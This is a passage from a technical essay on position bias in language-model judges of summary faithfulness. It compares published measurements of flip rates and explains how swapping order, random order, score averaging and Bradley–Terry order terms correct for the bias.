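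Asking a narrower question did not make GPT-4 noticeably more consistent than it had been on chatbot answers. Its bias also ran in the opposite direction from the one Zheng and colleagues found. The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Huang and colleagues took most of it from Zheng's prompt. But the task and the texts were different, and the texts came after a long article. A researcher therefore can't measure GPT-4's bias on one task and use that figure to correct its verdicts on another.

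The summaries were also close in quality. Human annotators found that the articles supported 92 to 98% of the sentences from three of the systems and 78% of those from Vicuna-7B. Huang and colleagues report that position bias was strongest when two summaries were similarly good.

#### The duplicated summaries

In another test, Huang and colleagues made a longer version of each summary by repeating its text. The repetition adds no claims, so both versions are equally faithful. When GPT-4 compared them directly, it preferred the original in 0.20% of cases and never preferred the longer version. It evidently called almost all the other cases ties.

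When GPT-4 scored each version separately, it gave the original the higher faithfulness score in 41.44% of cases and the longer version the higher score in 20.58%. GPT-4 could recognise that two texts had the same content when given both together, but it scored them inconsistently when given each alone. The side-by-side result also suggests that its preference for whichever text came second was too weak to override an obvious tie.

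#### Agreement with people

Huang and colleagues compared human annotations with the results of several ways of using GPT-4. The annotators, 16 crowdworkers who had passed three rounds of tests, marked, for each sentence, whether any of the ten articles supported it. Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. As a percentage, 100 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

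| GPT-4's method | Kendall's tau with human faithfulness labels |
|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries in both orders | 26.68 |
| Scoring one summary on a scale | 21.18 |
| Labelling one summary faithful or unfaithful | 18.54 |

Comparing in both orders did best, and Huang and colleagues recommend it for faithfulness when the budget allows. It cost them about $200 per pair of models. But even its score of 26.68 is low. If neither ranking had ties, that score would mean GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on the order of about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

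There is no figure for comparing the summaries in only one order, so the results don't show how much the second call helped. GPT-4 may also have disagreed with the annotators partly because it checked the summaries against one article at a time, while they accepted support from any of the ten. A sentence that accurately reports something found in only one article would look unfaithful to the other nine.

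### Newer judges and the position of the article

Zarei, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). They had four open models summarise each of 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. This gave six pairs of summaries per article, or 1,200 pairs in total. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1.

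At first, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons, although the average difference in length between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. Zarei and colleagues therefore required every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article. A program counted the words in each draft and sent the count back to the model until the draft was within 10% of the target. After this, the average difference was about one word, and the longer summary won about 57% of the time.

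They then asked each judge which summary it preferred, without allowing a tie. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, and tried placing the article before and after the summaries. Each row of the table covers 1,200 pairs.

| Judge | Layout | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article last | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
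| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article last | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article last | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article last | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. Moving the article therefore reversed the direction of the bias for three of the four judges. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which favoured the second summary even when the article came first. GPT-4 did the same in DiverseSumm, where the article also came first. This pattern may therefore not hold for the GPT-4 family, though two cases are limited evidence.

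Some of the flips were random. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, with the article last. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts from one run to the next and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 4.1%, but GPT-5-mini changed 12.8% and GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%. A judge that varies as much as GPT-OSS-120b would appear to flip on about 15% of pairs even if the order had no effect. Random variation probably explains much of that model's 23.7% flip rate with the article last, where its flips were almost evenly split between the slots.

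#### A tie option and written reflection

Zarei and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of order. The first was to let the judge call the summaries equal. On its own, this made flips less common in seven of the eight settings, but in six of them it raised the total number of inconsistent pairs. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the model now picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

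When the article came first in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% after a tie option was added, even though the model almost never used that option. Evidently, a small change in wording can alter the size of the bias.

The other method, reflection, had the judge write a separate analysis of each summary before comparing the two. The judge then compared the summaries in both orders, using the same analyses each time. In this experiment, it gave separate verdicts on faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and fluency.

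Combining reflection with a tie option gave the fewest inconsistent pairs in all eight settings, cutting inconsistency by 44 to 65%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 82.2% of pairs with neither method, 61.1% with only the tie option, 63.2% with only reflection and 36.4% with both.

That reduction would look smaller against a more natural baseline. Without a tie option, the judge had to pick the more fluent of two summaries even when both were perfectly fluent, which makes flips more likely. Compared with simply asking the judge which summary it preferred, the combination raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency from 28.0% to 36.0% when the article came first, but it lowered inconsistency for the other three judges in both layouts.

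Most of the remaining consistency came from ties. The combined method named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29% of pairs. The verdicts on faithfulness show the same pattern:

| Judge | Layout | Same winner | Flip | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 10.8% | 2.8% | 16.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article last | 6.8% | 2.4% | 17.8% | 73.0% |
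| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15.9% | 5.5% | 20.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article last | 14.7% | 10.8% | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 15.3% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article last | 12.2% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 15.9% | 0.6% | 7.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article last | 22.7% | 1.2% | 10.2% | 66.0% |

Flips on faithfulness were rare here, but a low flip rate can be misleading when a judge seldom picks a winner. With the article last, GPT-5-mini picked a winner in both orders on about a quarter of the pairs, and 42% of those were flips. With the article first, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 0.5% of the pairs where it picked a winner in both orders.

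None of these numbers measure accuracy. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so they can't say whether the tied summaries were equally faithful or whether the consistent winners deserved to win. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. The four judges also disagreed with one another, even after Zarei and colleagues combined both orders into one verdict per pair. Agreement between judges on overall preference was only 0.29 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

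### Differences between current models

Zhang and colleagues found even larger differences between judges. They showed GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, with each pair in both orders. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimate of β, shows how often the judge would pick the second summary if it saw no difference in content and had to choose.

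| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Estimated β | Second slot's share on an equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 pairs | 68 pairs | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 pairs | 273 pairs | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 pair | 794 pairs | −2.35 | 99% |

The paper's main experiments use 1,000 pairs. If the flip counts are also out of 1,000, the verdict flipped for about 11% of pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% with GPT-4o-mini and 80% with Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was released more than two years after GPT-4, so newer judges are not necessarily less biased.

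Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, because their range of plausible values for β includes zero. The raw counts suggest a slight preference for the second slot, since chance would produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38 less than 1% of the time. Either way, position affects DeepSeek-V4-Flash much less than it affects the other two judges.

Most of the judges in these two studies are small, inexpensive models, and GPT-5-mini ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so their flip rates are a poor guide to those of the largest models available in late 2026. Anyone using one of these larger models as a judge can measure its flip rate on a sample of their own pairs, which takes one extra call per pair.

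### Possible causes

One possible cause, which Zheng and colleagues suspected, is the left-to-right design of causal transformers, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first text when processing the second, but not the other way round. Zarei and colleagues also cite research showing that such models give extra weight to early positions.

A fixed preference for early text can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 favoured the first slot for chatbot answers and the second for the DiverseSumm summaries. The judges in the *Guardian* study also switched which slot they favoured when the article's position in the prompt changed. Reading order may still contribute, but its effect seems to depend on what else is in the prompt.

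The judge may instead prefer a label. The text in the first slot is usually called "A", so swapping the texts doesn't separate a preference for the slot from a preference for the letter. Zheng and colleagues tested this by renaming the two assistants in the prompt. The change clearly affected Claude-v1, which had favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs but now did so on only 11.2% and favoured the second on 28.7%. GPT-4 hardly changed, going from 30.0% to 28.7% for the first slot, so its bias came mostly from the position. Labels can't explain the reversals in the *Guardian* study either, because the first summary was "A" in both layouts.

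Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judge falls back on position when it can't find a difference in quality. This fits the evidence that verdicts on close pairs flip more often, and their finding that, with reflection and a tie option, informativeness produced the most inconsistent verdicts. To judge informativeness, a model has to decide which facts matter more, and two summaries of equal length can reasonably include different facts.

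Their data give this idea only limited support. If position decides the verdict when two summaries are hard to tell apart, one might expect flips to be concentrated among the most similar pairs. But the pairs that flipped were barely more similar in wording than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure. Similar wording isn't the same as similar quality, so this doesn't refute the idea. A constant bias towards one slot would also produce more flips on close pairs, as the formula with θ and β shows, even if the judge relied on position no more for those pairs than for others. Neither account explains why the favoured slot is sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

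The other cause that Zheng and colleagues proposed is training data, but they left it for later work, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate causes. All of these studies infer the cause from the judge's answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for judge bias more directly, in a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it reads. It then changes those activations to see whether the bias changes too. Such an experiment on position bias could test whether the judge has a constant bias towards one slot or relies on position only when the texts are hard to tell apart.

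## What swapping the order corrects and what it leaves

An evaluator can put system X's text first on every item, randomize the order for each item, or call the judge twice on each item, once in each order. These designs can produce different winners even with the same texts and judge.

### Three designs on the same 1,000 pairs

Suppose somebody knows which text a judge would pick in each order for 1,000 pairs. Leaving aside pairs that tie in only one order, there are five groups:

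| Group | Symbol | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | W | 350 |
| Y wins in both orders | L | 250 |
| Tie in both orders | T | 200 |
| Flip: the first slot wins twice | F₁ | 20 |
| Flip: the second slot wins twice | F₂ | 180 |

The numbers are invented, but Huang and colleagues found a similar lean towards the second slot when GPT-4 judged faithfulness.

With X always first, X wins the first-slot flips and Y wins the second-slot flips:

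X wins = W + F₁ = 350 + 20 = 370

Y wins = L + F₂ = 250 + 180 = 430

With X always first, Y wins by 60 pairs, even though the judge preferred X more often in the pairs where order made no difference. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a researcher could report a significant win for Y. With Y always first, X would win 530 to 270. A fixed order raises or lowers X's lead by F₁ − F₂, here 160 pairs, depending on which comes first. Judging more items in the same order doesn't help, because the error grows with the number of items.

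If the program draws the order at random for each pair, X can expect to win half of the flips:

expected X wins = W + ½(F₁ + F₂) = 350 + 100 = 450

expected Y wins = L + ½(F₁ + F₂) = 250 + 100 = 350

Many GPT-4 evaluations use this design. One example is the comparison of summaries in *β-DPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences.

In the both-order design, a text wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. X then wins 350 pairs, Y wins 250, and the other 400 are ties. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in their own experiments and called it the conservative choice. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language-model judges, researchers have also widely adopted it to produce training feedback.

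| Design | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 370 | 430 | 200 | −60 |
| Y always first | 530 | 270 | 200 | +260 |
| Random order (expected) | 450 | 350 | 200 | +100 |
| Both orders | 350 | 250 | 400 | +100 |

The last two designs give X the same expected lead, W − L, or 10 points. Random order splits the flips evenly between the systems on average, and the both-order rule counts them for neither. This result follows from counting alone, so it holds whatever makes the judge favour a slot.

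### What random order hides

The win rates still differ, even though the texts and the judge are the same. X wins 45% of the pairs when the order is random and 35% when each pair is judged in both orders. The random-order result counts 200 flips as ordinary wins and losses, and a reader can't tell them apart from verdicts that would survive a swap. Papers with different designs can therefore be compared on win margin, or on win rate with each tie counted as half a win (55% in both designs here), but not on raw win rate.

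Flips also pull the win share towards one half when the order is random, so the more often a judge flips, the closer two systems look. Among pairs with a winner, X wins 58.3% in the both-order design (350 of 600) and 56.3% in random order (450 of 800).

Random order adds some luck as well. Each flip moves X's lead up or down by one, depending on the draw, so the standard deviation of the lead is

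√(F₁ + F₂) = √200 ≈ 14 pairs

About 95% of draws would give X a lead of between 72 and 128 pairs. Zheng and colleagues describe random positions as effective at a large scale, and the formula shows why. With the two texts in random order, SCOPE led its baseline by 1,333 of ToTTo's 7,700 tables. Even if the order had decided 20% of the 7,700 verdicts, the standard deviation of that lead would be only about 39 tables. Luck matters more on a small test set. In Zheng and colleagues' test of near-identical answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 28 of the 80 questions. With random order, that would give the lead a standard deviation of 5.3 questions, or 6.6 percentage points.

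The both-order design removes this luck, but it counts two different results as ties. Of the 400 ties in the example, 200 are pairs that the judge called equal in both orders, and 200 are pairs for which it chose a different winner in each order. A published tie rate of 40% would therefore suggest twice as many equally faithful pairs as the judge called equal in both orders.

When a judge picks the same winners after the order is swapped, its choices rarely contradict one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary 1 to summary 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. They counted only sets of three summaries for which the judge, with no tie option, picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if winners were picked at random. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets qualified, depending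 on the judge and the layout.

### Pairs that tie in only one order

Researchers differ on how to count a pair when the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, the pair is a tie. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training a chatbot with fewer examples, counts it as a win and records a tie only if the judge ties twice or picks a different system each time.

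Suppose 100 of the 200 stable ties in the example were really pairs of this kind, and that X won in one order on 70 of them and Y won in one order on the other 30.

| Design | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 485 | 365 | 150 | +120 |
| Both orders, one win and one tie = tie | 350 | 250 | 400 | +100 |
| Both orders, one win and one tie = win | 420 | 280 | 300 | +140 |

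The random-order and both-order designs no longer agree, because random order yields the winning verdict on only half of the pairs that get a win in one order and a tie in the other. Counting each of these pairs as half a win would make the two designs agree again, with a lead of 120.

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of judge. When Zarei and colleagues combined a tie option with written reflection and put the article last, GPT-4o-mini named the same winner in both orders in 8.9% of cases and a winner in only one order in another 27.1%. The strict rule would count only the first group, while the lenient rule would count both and produce a winner in 36.0% of cases.

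### Drawing and recording the order

The program should randomize the order separately for each item. If it randomized only once for the whole run, the expected lead in the first example would still be 100 pairs, but the actual lead would be either −60 or +260. The standard deviation of the lead would be 160 pairs instead of 14.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a paper on training models with representative panels of people, randomises the order of the answers for every call, although its judges showed little position bias. They ranked five answers at a time, and the answer in each slot was ranked first in 17.9 to 22.4% of rankings, where an even split would be 20%. Swapping the order of two texts takes one extra call, but five texts have 120 possible orders, so running them all would be impractical.

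Another option is to put X first on exactly half of the items, chosen at random. This helps only a little: in the 1,000-pair example, it would lower the standard deviation from 14.1 to 13.2 pairs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found much the same in a related test that varied the order of the score options in a prompt for rating single texts. With ten orderings per item, the judges' scores agreed with human scores almost equally well whether the orderings were exactly balanced or random. A fixed ordering did clearly worse only with strongly biased judges.

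The program also has to record which system's text came first in each comparison so that it can convert the judge's letter back to a system. Without this conversion, a random-order run would count wins by slot instead of by system. In the example, it would report about 320 wins for A and 480 for B, whichever system was better.

That tally of letters is still worth publishing, because the difference between A and B, −160, is an estimate of F₁ − F₂ and requires no extra calls. But it can't reveal flips that cancel out. With 100 flips towards each slot, the counts of A and B would be equal, and the order would still decide 200 verdicts.

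Measuring the full flip rate requires judging the same pairs in both orders, but someone using random order can do this for just a random sample of pairs. With 300 pairs and a true flip rate of 20%, the estimate would usually fall within about 4.5 points of the true rate. When Zarei and colleagues ran their plain preference test three times on 300 pairs, the flip rate for each judge and prompt varied by 1.3 to 5.7 points, even for judges that changed more than a tenth of their individual verdicts.

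Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting three figures together:

- total disagreement, the share of pairs with a flip or with a tie in only one order
- winner coverage, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders
- tie-adjusted bias, the share of flips among pairs with a winner named both times

In the first example these are 20%, 60% and 25%. The last figure shows when a judge flips rarely only because it rarely chooses one text over the other. With reflection and a tie option, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was below 10%, but its tie-adjusted bias was 42% with the article first and 51% with the article last. When it chose a text in both orders, it picked the same position both times about as often as it would have by choosing at random.

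### Averaging scores and probabilities

Counting every flip as a tie ignores the size of the score gaps. Suppose the judge gives X 8 points and Y 7 when X comes first, then gives Y 9 and X 6 when Y comes first. The text shown first wins both times, so the pair is a flip. But Y won by three points and X by one, which suggests a preference for Y.

Wang and colleagues keep this information with a method they call balanced position calibration. They ask the judge for k pairs of scores in each order, and average all the scores for each text:

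final score of a text = (sum of its k scores in the first slot + sum of its k scores in the second slot) / 2k

In the example, with k = 1, Y's final score is 8 and X's is 7, so Y wins. If the first slot always adds the same number of points, both texts gain equally and the bias cancels.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT's and Vicuna's answers to 80 questions. Three of them chose between the two answers to each question, and the majority verdict was taken as correct. In every row of the table, the judge explained its reasoning before giving scores, and the program averaged six sets of scores per question. For the single-order rows, the researchers chose the order of the answers at random and averaged the accuracy over 100 runs.

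| Judge | Orders | Accuracy | Cost for 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six in one order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
| GPT-4 | Three in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| ChatGPT | Six in one order | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| ChatGPT | Three in each order | 58.7% | $0.34 |

This comparison directly tests random order against both orders at the same cost. GPT-4 gained 1.6 points from using both orders, or about one question out of 80, which is too little to show a real advantage. ChatGPT, which had a much stronger position bias, gained about two and a half questions. GPT-4 improved more from the other changes. When it gave a single verdict in random order, with the scores before the explanation, it was right 52.7% of the time. On average, each of the three authors matched the majority on 71.7% of the questions, so most of GPT-4's errors had little to do with order.

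Some models also provide the probability of each possible answer. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, use these probabilities to measure how strongly a judge prefers one summary:

p(A) = P("Summary A") / (P("Summary A") + P("Summary B"))

If the model returns only text, a program can call it several times and use the share of answers that pick A as an estimate of the probability of A. It can then average the probability for text X over both orders.

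Simple averaging can understate a judge's preference, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL*. Suppose a judge picks X 11.9% of the time when X comes first and 98.2% when X comes second. The average is 55%, which suggests the judge is nearly indifferent. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 73%. If position adds a constant to the log-odds, 73% is how often the judge would pick X without position bias. They prove that under this assumption the simple average favours the same text but is always closer to one half.

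When the bias is mild, the choice between a simple average and a log-odds average hardly matters. In the 1,000-pair example, X won 46.25% of the decided verdicts when it came first and 66.25% when it came second. The simple average of the two is 56.25%, and the log-odds average is 56.5%.

Liusie and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only one call per pair. They multiply the odds of "Summary A" by a constant, chosen so that A wins half of all comparisons. This works only if each system comes first equally often. If the better system always came first, A should win more than half the time, and the correction would remove part of a real difference. They tested the correction on small open models, where it improved agreement with human rankings, especially when the judge was strongly biased.

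### Bradley–Terry models with an order term

With more than two systems, a statistical model can estimate their quality and the judge's bias together. In a Bradley–Terry model, each system has a score s, and the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. Cai and colleagues add an order term:

log (P(X wins) / P(Y wins)) = s_X − s_Y + a·b

Here a is +1 if X comes first and −1 if X comes second, and b is the judge's position bias, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. The formula resembles the one with θ and β in *BayesJudge*, but each system has a single score for all its comparisons, so a few numbers describe every pair of systems. After fitting the model, Cai and colleagues drop a·b and rank the systems by their scores.

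If X always comes first, the data determine only the sum s_X − s_Y + b. Randomizing the order makes it possible to estimate s_X − s_Y and b separately, because X comes first on some items and second on others. This requires no second call on any item, but the program must record the order used for each one.

Cai and colleagues show that the bias can be recoverable even when each pair of systems appears in only one order. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding up the three log-odds cancels all the scores:

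(s_X − s_Y + b) + (s_Y − s_Z + b) + (s_Z − s_X + b) = 3b

An evaluation that compares every system only with a baseline, as Duong and colleagues did with GPT-4, has no such loop. If the baseline always came second, b would add the same amount to every system's lead. The ranking of the other systems would not change, but the results would not show whether any of them beat the baseline.

DIAL uses this model to combine many judges, then adjusts the result with a small number of human comparisons. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of chatbot answers, presenting every comparison in both orders. For five judges that were sensitive to order, they then made a version of the data with only 5% of comparisons in the swapped order. A model that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the versions of DIAL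 with an order term stayed stable. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position further worsened the pooled model and also hurt a version of DIAL without the order term.

The order term should help most on data with unbalanced orders, such as an old data set whose creators recorded the order but didn't balance it. With balanced orders, a simple average already favours the right text in each pair under this model.

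The model makes two assumptions that fit faithfulness comparisons poorly. It assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every item, so a researcher would need to estimate b again for each task and prompt layout. It also doesn't allow for ties, which Cai and colleagues leave to later work. Dropping ties would discard 47% of GPT-4's verdicts on SCOPE for ToTTo. Zhang and colleagues include a tie term in *BayesJudge* and prove that if a judge has to pick a winner, you can't infer from its verdicts how many pairs it would have called equal.

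### What the second call costs

Judging every pair twice doubles the number of calls. At the prices Duong and colleagues paid, evaluating one system on ToTTo would have cost about $320 instead of $160.

Zheng and colleagues' rule makes many of the second calls unnecessary. If the judge declares a tie on the first call, the final result is a tie regardless of the second, so the program can skip the second call. SCOPE tied with its baseline on 85% of the E2E items, so a full both-order result would have needed only about 15% more calls. It would have needed 53% more on ToTTo and 97% more on XSum. The shortcut still finds every flip, since a flip requires a winner on the first call. It misses some pairs that tie in only one order, so it doesn't work for rules that give those pairs a full or half win.

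When more test items are available, new items can be a better use of the money than second calls. In the 1,000-pair example, 2,000 calls could cover 1,000 items in both orders or 2,000 similar items in random order. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of the win margin would be 2.4 points with both orders and 2.0 with random order. Random order loses this advantage only when flips are about as common as consistent winners. With a fixed set of 1,000 items, using both orders is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4 points against 2.8 for one call per item in random order.

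These figures concern only the margin between systems. Someone who needs to know which text in each pair is more faithful, for instance to choose training examples, can't rely on flips averaging out. A single verdict in random order might be one that would change if the texts were swapped, so a second call in the opposite order is more useful there.

*JudgeLM* (2023), a paper on training smaller models as judges, criticises judging each pair in both orders as a compromise that takes twice as long and leaves the judge as biased as before. It proposes training the judge on each example in both orders, with the scores swapped to match. This could reduce the bias itself, but a researcher would have to train a judge and still swap the order of some pairs to check whether the training worked.

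### Why an instruction is not enough

It is easy to add a sentence telling the judge to ignore the order, but GPT-4 still favoured one slot when Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues included one in their prompts. Neither study ran the same prompt without the instruction, so it may have reduced the bias somewhat or done nothing.

The judge also can't check within a single call whether its choice depends on the order of the texts, because it sees them in only one order. That check requires a second call with the order swapped.

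Rewording a prompt can even reverse a judge's position bias. When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option to a prompt that put the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose a tie on only 0.5% of calls, but the share of its verdicts favouring the first summary rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. An instruction about order could have similar side effects, which a researcher would notice only by swapping the texts or counting how often the judge chose each letter.

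## How the judge prompt is written

A judge prompt has to define what counts as an error and how to choose between two texts that both contain one. Duong and colleagues wrote four versions of their prompt for different kinds of source. The versions look similar, but small differences in wording can change which text should win.

### SCOPE's four prompts

All four prompts start by giving GPT-4 the role of a judge in a competition and stating the task. They then present the source and the two labelled texts, followed by a definition of faithfulness and the answer format.

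| Data sets | Competition | Source | Task | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo, E2E, WebNLG | data-to-text | data about a named entity | pick the description that "more accurately reflects" the data | Generation A, Generation B |
| FeTaQA | data question answering | data and a question | pick the answer that "more accurately and faithfully responds to the question" | Answer A, Answer B |
| XSum | article summarisation | a news article | pick the summary that "more accurately and faithfully reflects" the article | Answer A, Answer B |
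| SAMSum | conversation summarisation | a messenger conversation | pick the summary that "more accurately and faithfully reflects" the conversation | Answer A, Answer B |

Every version of the prompt defines a faithful text as one that contains only information "directly inferable" from the source. The judge is told to answer "Tie" if the two texts are "equally faithful". The paper does not include the prompt for PubMed, the seventh data set.

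A prompt needs to define "faithful" because the word has other meanings. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare the faithfulness of two pieces of reasoning. They meant how accurately the reasoning explained a model's final answer, not how faithful it was to a source document.

In the data-to-text version, the task and the definition don't quite match. A description that leaves out half the data arguably reflects it less accurately, but the definition covers only unsupported content. This may be why GPT-4 preferred the fuller sentence about the hurler Brian Corcoran, where a tie seemed right. The paper prints four WebNLG pairs that SCOPE won. In three of them, the baseline makes no clear unsupported claim, and its main fault is saying less. For example, one baseline text about Ciudad Ayala, Mexico, omits the type of government.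 It also shortens the city's name to "Ayala", so the omission may not be the only reason it lost.

The FeTaQA version adds another criterion because an answer also has to respond to the question. When asked for the area of Lake Pihlajavesi, the baseline gave the area and added that the lake is the sixth largest in Finland. SCOPE gave only the area, and GPT-4 preferred its answer. The printed data include a rank of 6 but don't mention Finland, so GPT-4 may have penalised the baseline for an unsupported detail. It may also have penalised the baseline for adding something the question didn't ask for.

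A tie option doesn't guarantee that GPT-4 will use it. In one SAMSum pair, the baseline wrote "Joana will bring Dixit and Carcassonne to Sandy" and SCOPE wrote "Joana will bring Dixit and Carcassonne games for Sandy". By the prompt's definition this is a tie, but GPT-4 chose SCOPE.

### How a table becomes text

Before GPT-4 can judge a description of a table, a program has to write the table out as text. The published prompts have only a slot for the result. In the paper's samples, each cell appears as a column name and a value, one after another. One FeTaQA item reads:

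- Candidate: Doug Forrester
- Candidate: Jon Corzine
- %: 53.5
- %: 43.0

Read in order, this list gives Forrester 53.5% of the vote. Both systems' answers give him 43.0%, which was the real result. Neither answer follows from the list, so if GPT-4 received this list, the verdict should have been a tie, but it chose the SCOPE answer. It may have received a fuller version of the table, used the result from its training data, or not checked which number belonged to which candidate.

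Another item lists the films *Skyfall* and *Spectre*, then the year 2015, a role and the year 2012. Both answers date the films correctly, but the list doesn't show which year goes with which film. Writing the table row by row would fix both items:

- Row 1: Candidate = Doug Forrester; % = 43.0
- Row 2: Candidate = Jon Corzine; % = 53.5

The samples may not show exactly what GPT-4 saw. For one question about votes in a 1946 by-election, the paper prints data about a discus thrower. This is probably a layout mistake, since both answers give the same vote counts.

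SCOPE's prompts also never tell GPT-4 to ignore what it learned in training. The phrase "without adding any external information" applies only to the texts being judged. If GPT-4's training data covered the election, it could accept a correct figure that the supplied data do not support.

How much of the table the program includes in the prompt also affects whether comparative claims, such as Corcoran being the top scorer, count as faithful. Duong and colleagues' annotators saw "an input table", and if it contained more cells than GPT-4's version, the same sentence could be faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other.

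The position of the source matters too, since moving the article reversed the direction of position bias for most judges in the *Guardian* study.

### Omissions and ties

The human annotators worked from different instructions than GPT-4. Their definition of a faithful text, one in which the table directly supports everything, is close to GPT-4's. But their instructions also include a rule that a description should not "distort, omit, or add information". An omission is an error under this rule but not under the definition, and the five annotators may have resolved the conflict in different ways from one another. Unlike GPT-4, they also had to call a tie whenever both texts had a fault.

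An invented example shows how much depends on these rules. The source is a restaurant entry:

| Name | Food | Price range | Area | Family-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Plough | Italian | cheap | riverside | yes |

Text A is "The Plough serves Italian food." Text B is "The Plough serves cheap Italian food in the riverside area, welcomes families and has a large garden." Text A leaves out three facts from the source and adds nothing. Text B includes every fact in the source but also mentions a large garden, which the source does not.

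| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's definition: only unsupported content counts | A |
| Annotators' instructions, if omissions don't count | A |
| Annotators' instructions, if omissions count | Tie, because both texts have a fault |
| Count all errors, including omissions | B, with one error against three |

Suppose text A also gives an invented opening date and text B invents two more details. GPT-4 should still choose A, because it has one unsupported claim and B has three. The annotators would have to call a tie, however they treated omissions.

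These differences could have shifted SCOPE's results in opposite directions. SCOPE reproduces more of the table than the baseline, so counting omissions would probably help it. The annotators' tie rule would turn some of its wins into ties. The human and GPT-4 win rates on ToTTo could therefore be close partly because the two effects offset each other.

Either definition of faithfulness can be reasonable, but a researcher comparing GPT-4 with people should give both the same one. If omissions matter, asking about them separately avoids having to decide how many missing facts are as bad as one invented fact.

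### When a prompt asks for concision

Changing the instructions in a judge prompt can change which system wins. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. SCOPE also uses DPO. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 judging the summaries in random order.

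"Direct Preference Optimization" uses two prompts to compare summaries of a forum post. The simple prompt asks which summary better covers the post's most important points. The concise prompt adds that the summary should leave out unimportant or irrelevant details, and that "a good summary is both precise and concise". These words were added because GPT-4, given the simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Both prompts ask GPT-4 to compare the summaries in one sentence and then answer "A" or "B", with no option for a tie.

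The table gives the win rates of three systems against the same model, which was trained with PPO, an older way of learning from preferences.

| System | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning without preferences | 27% | 32% | 43% |
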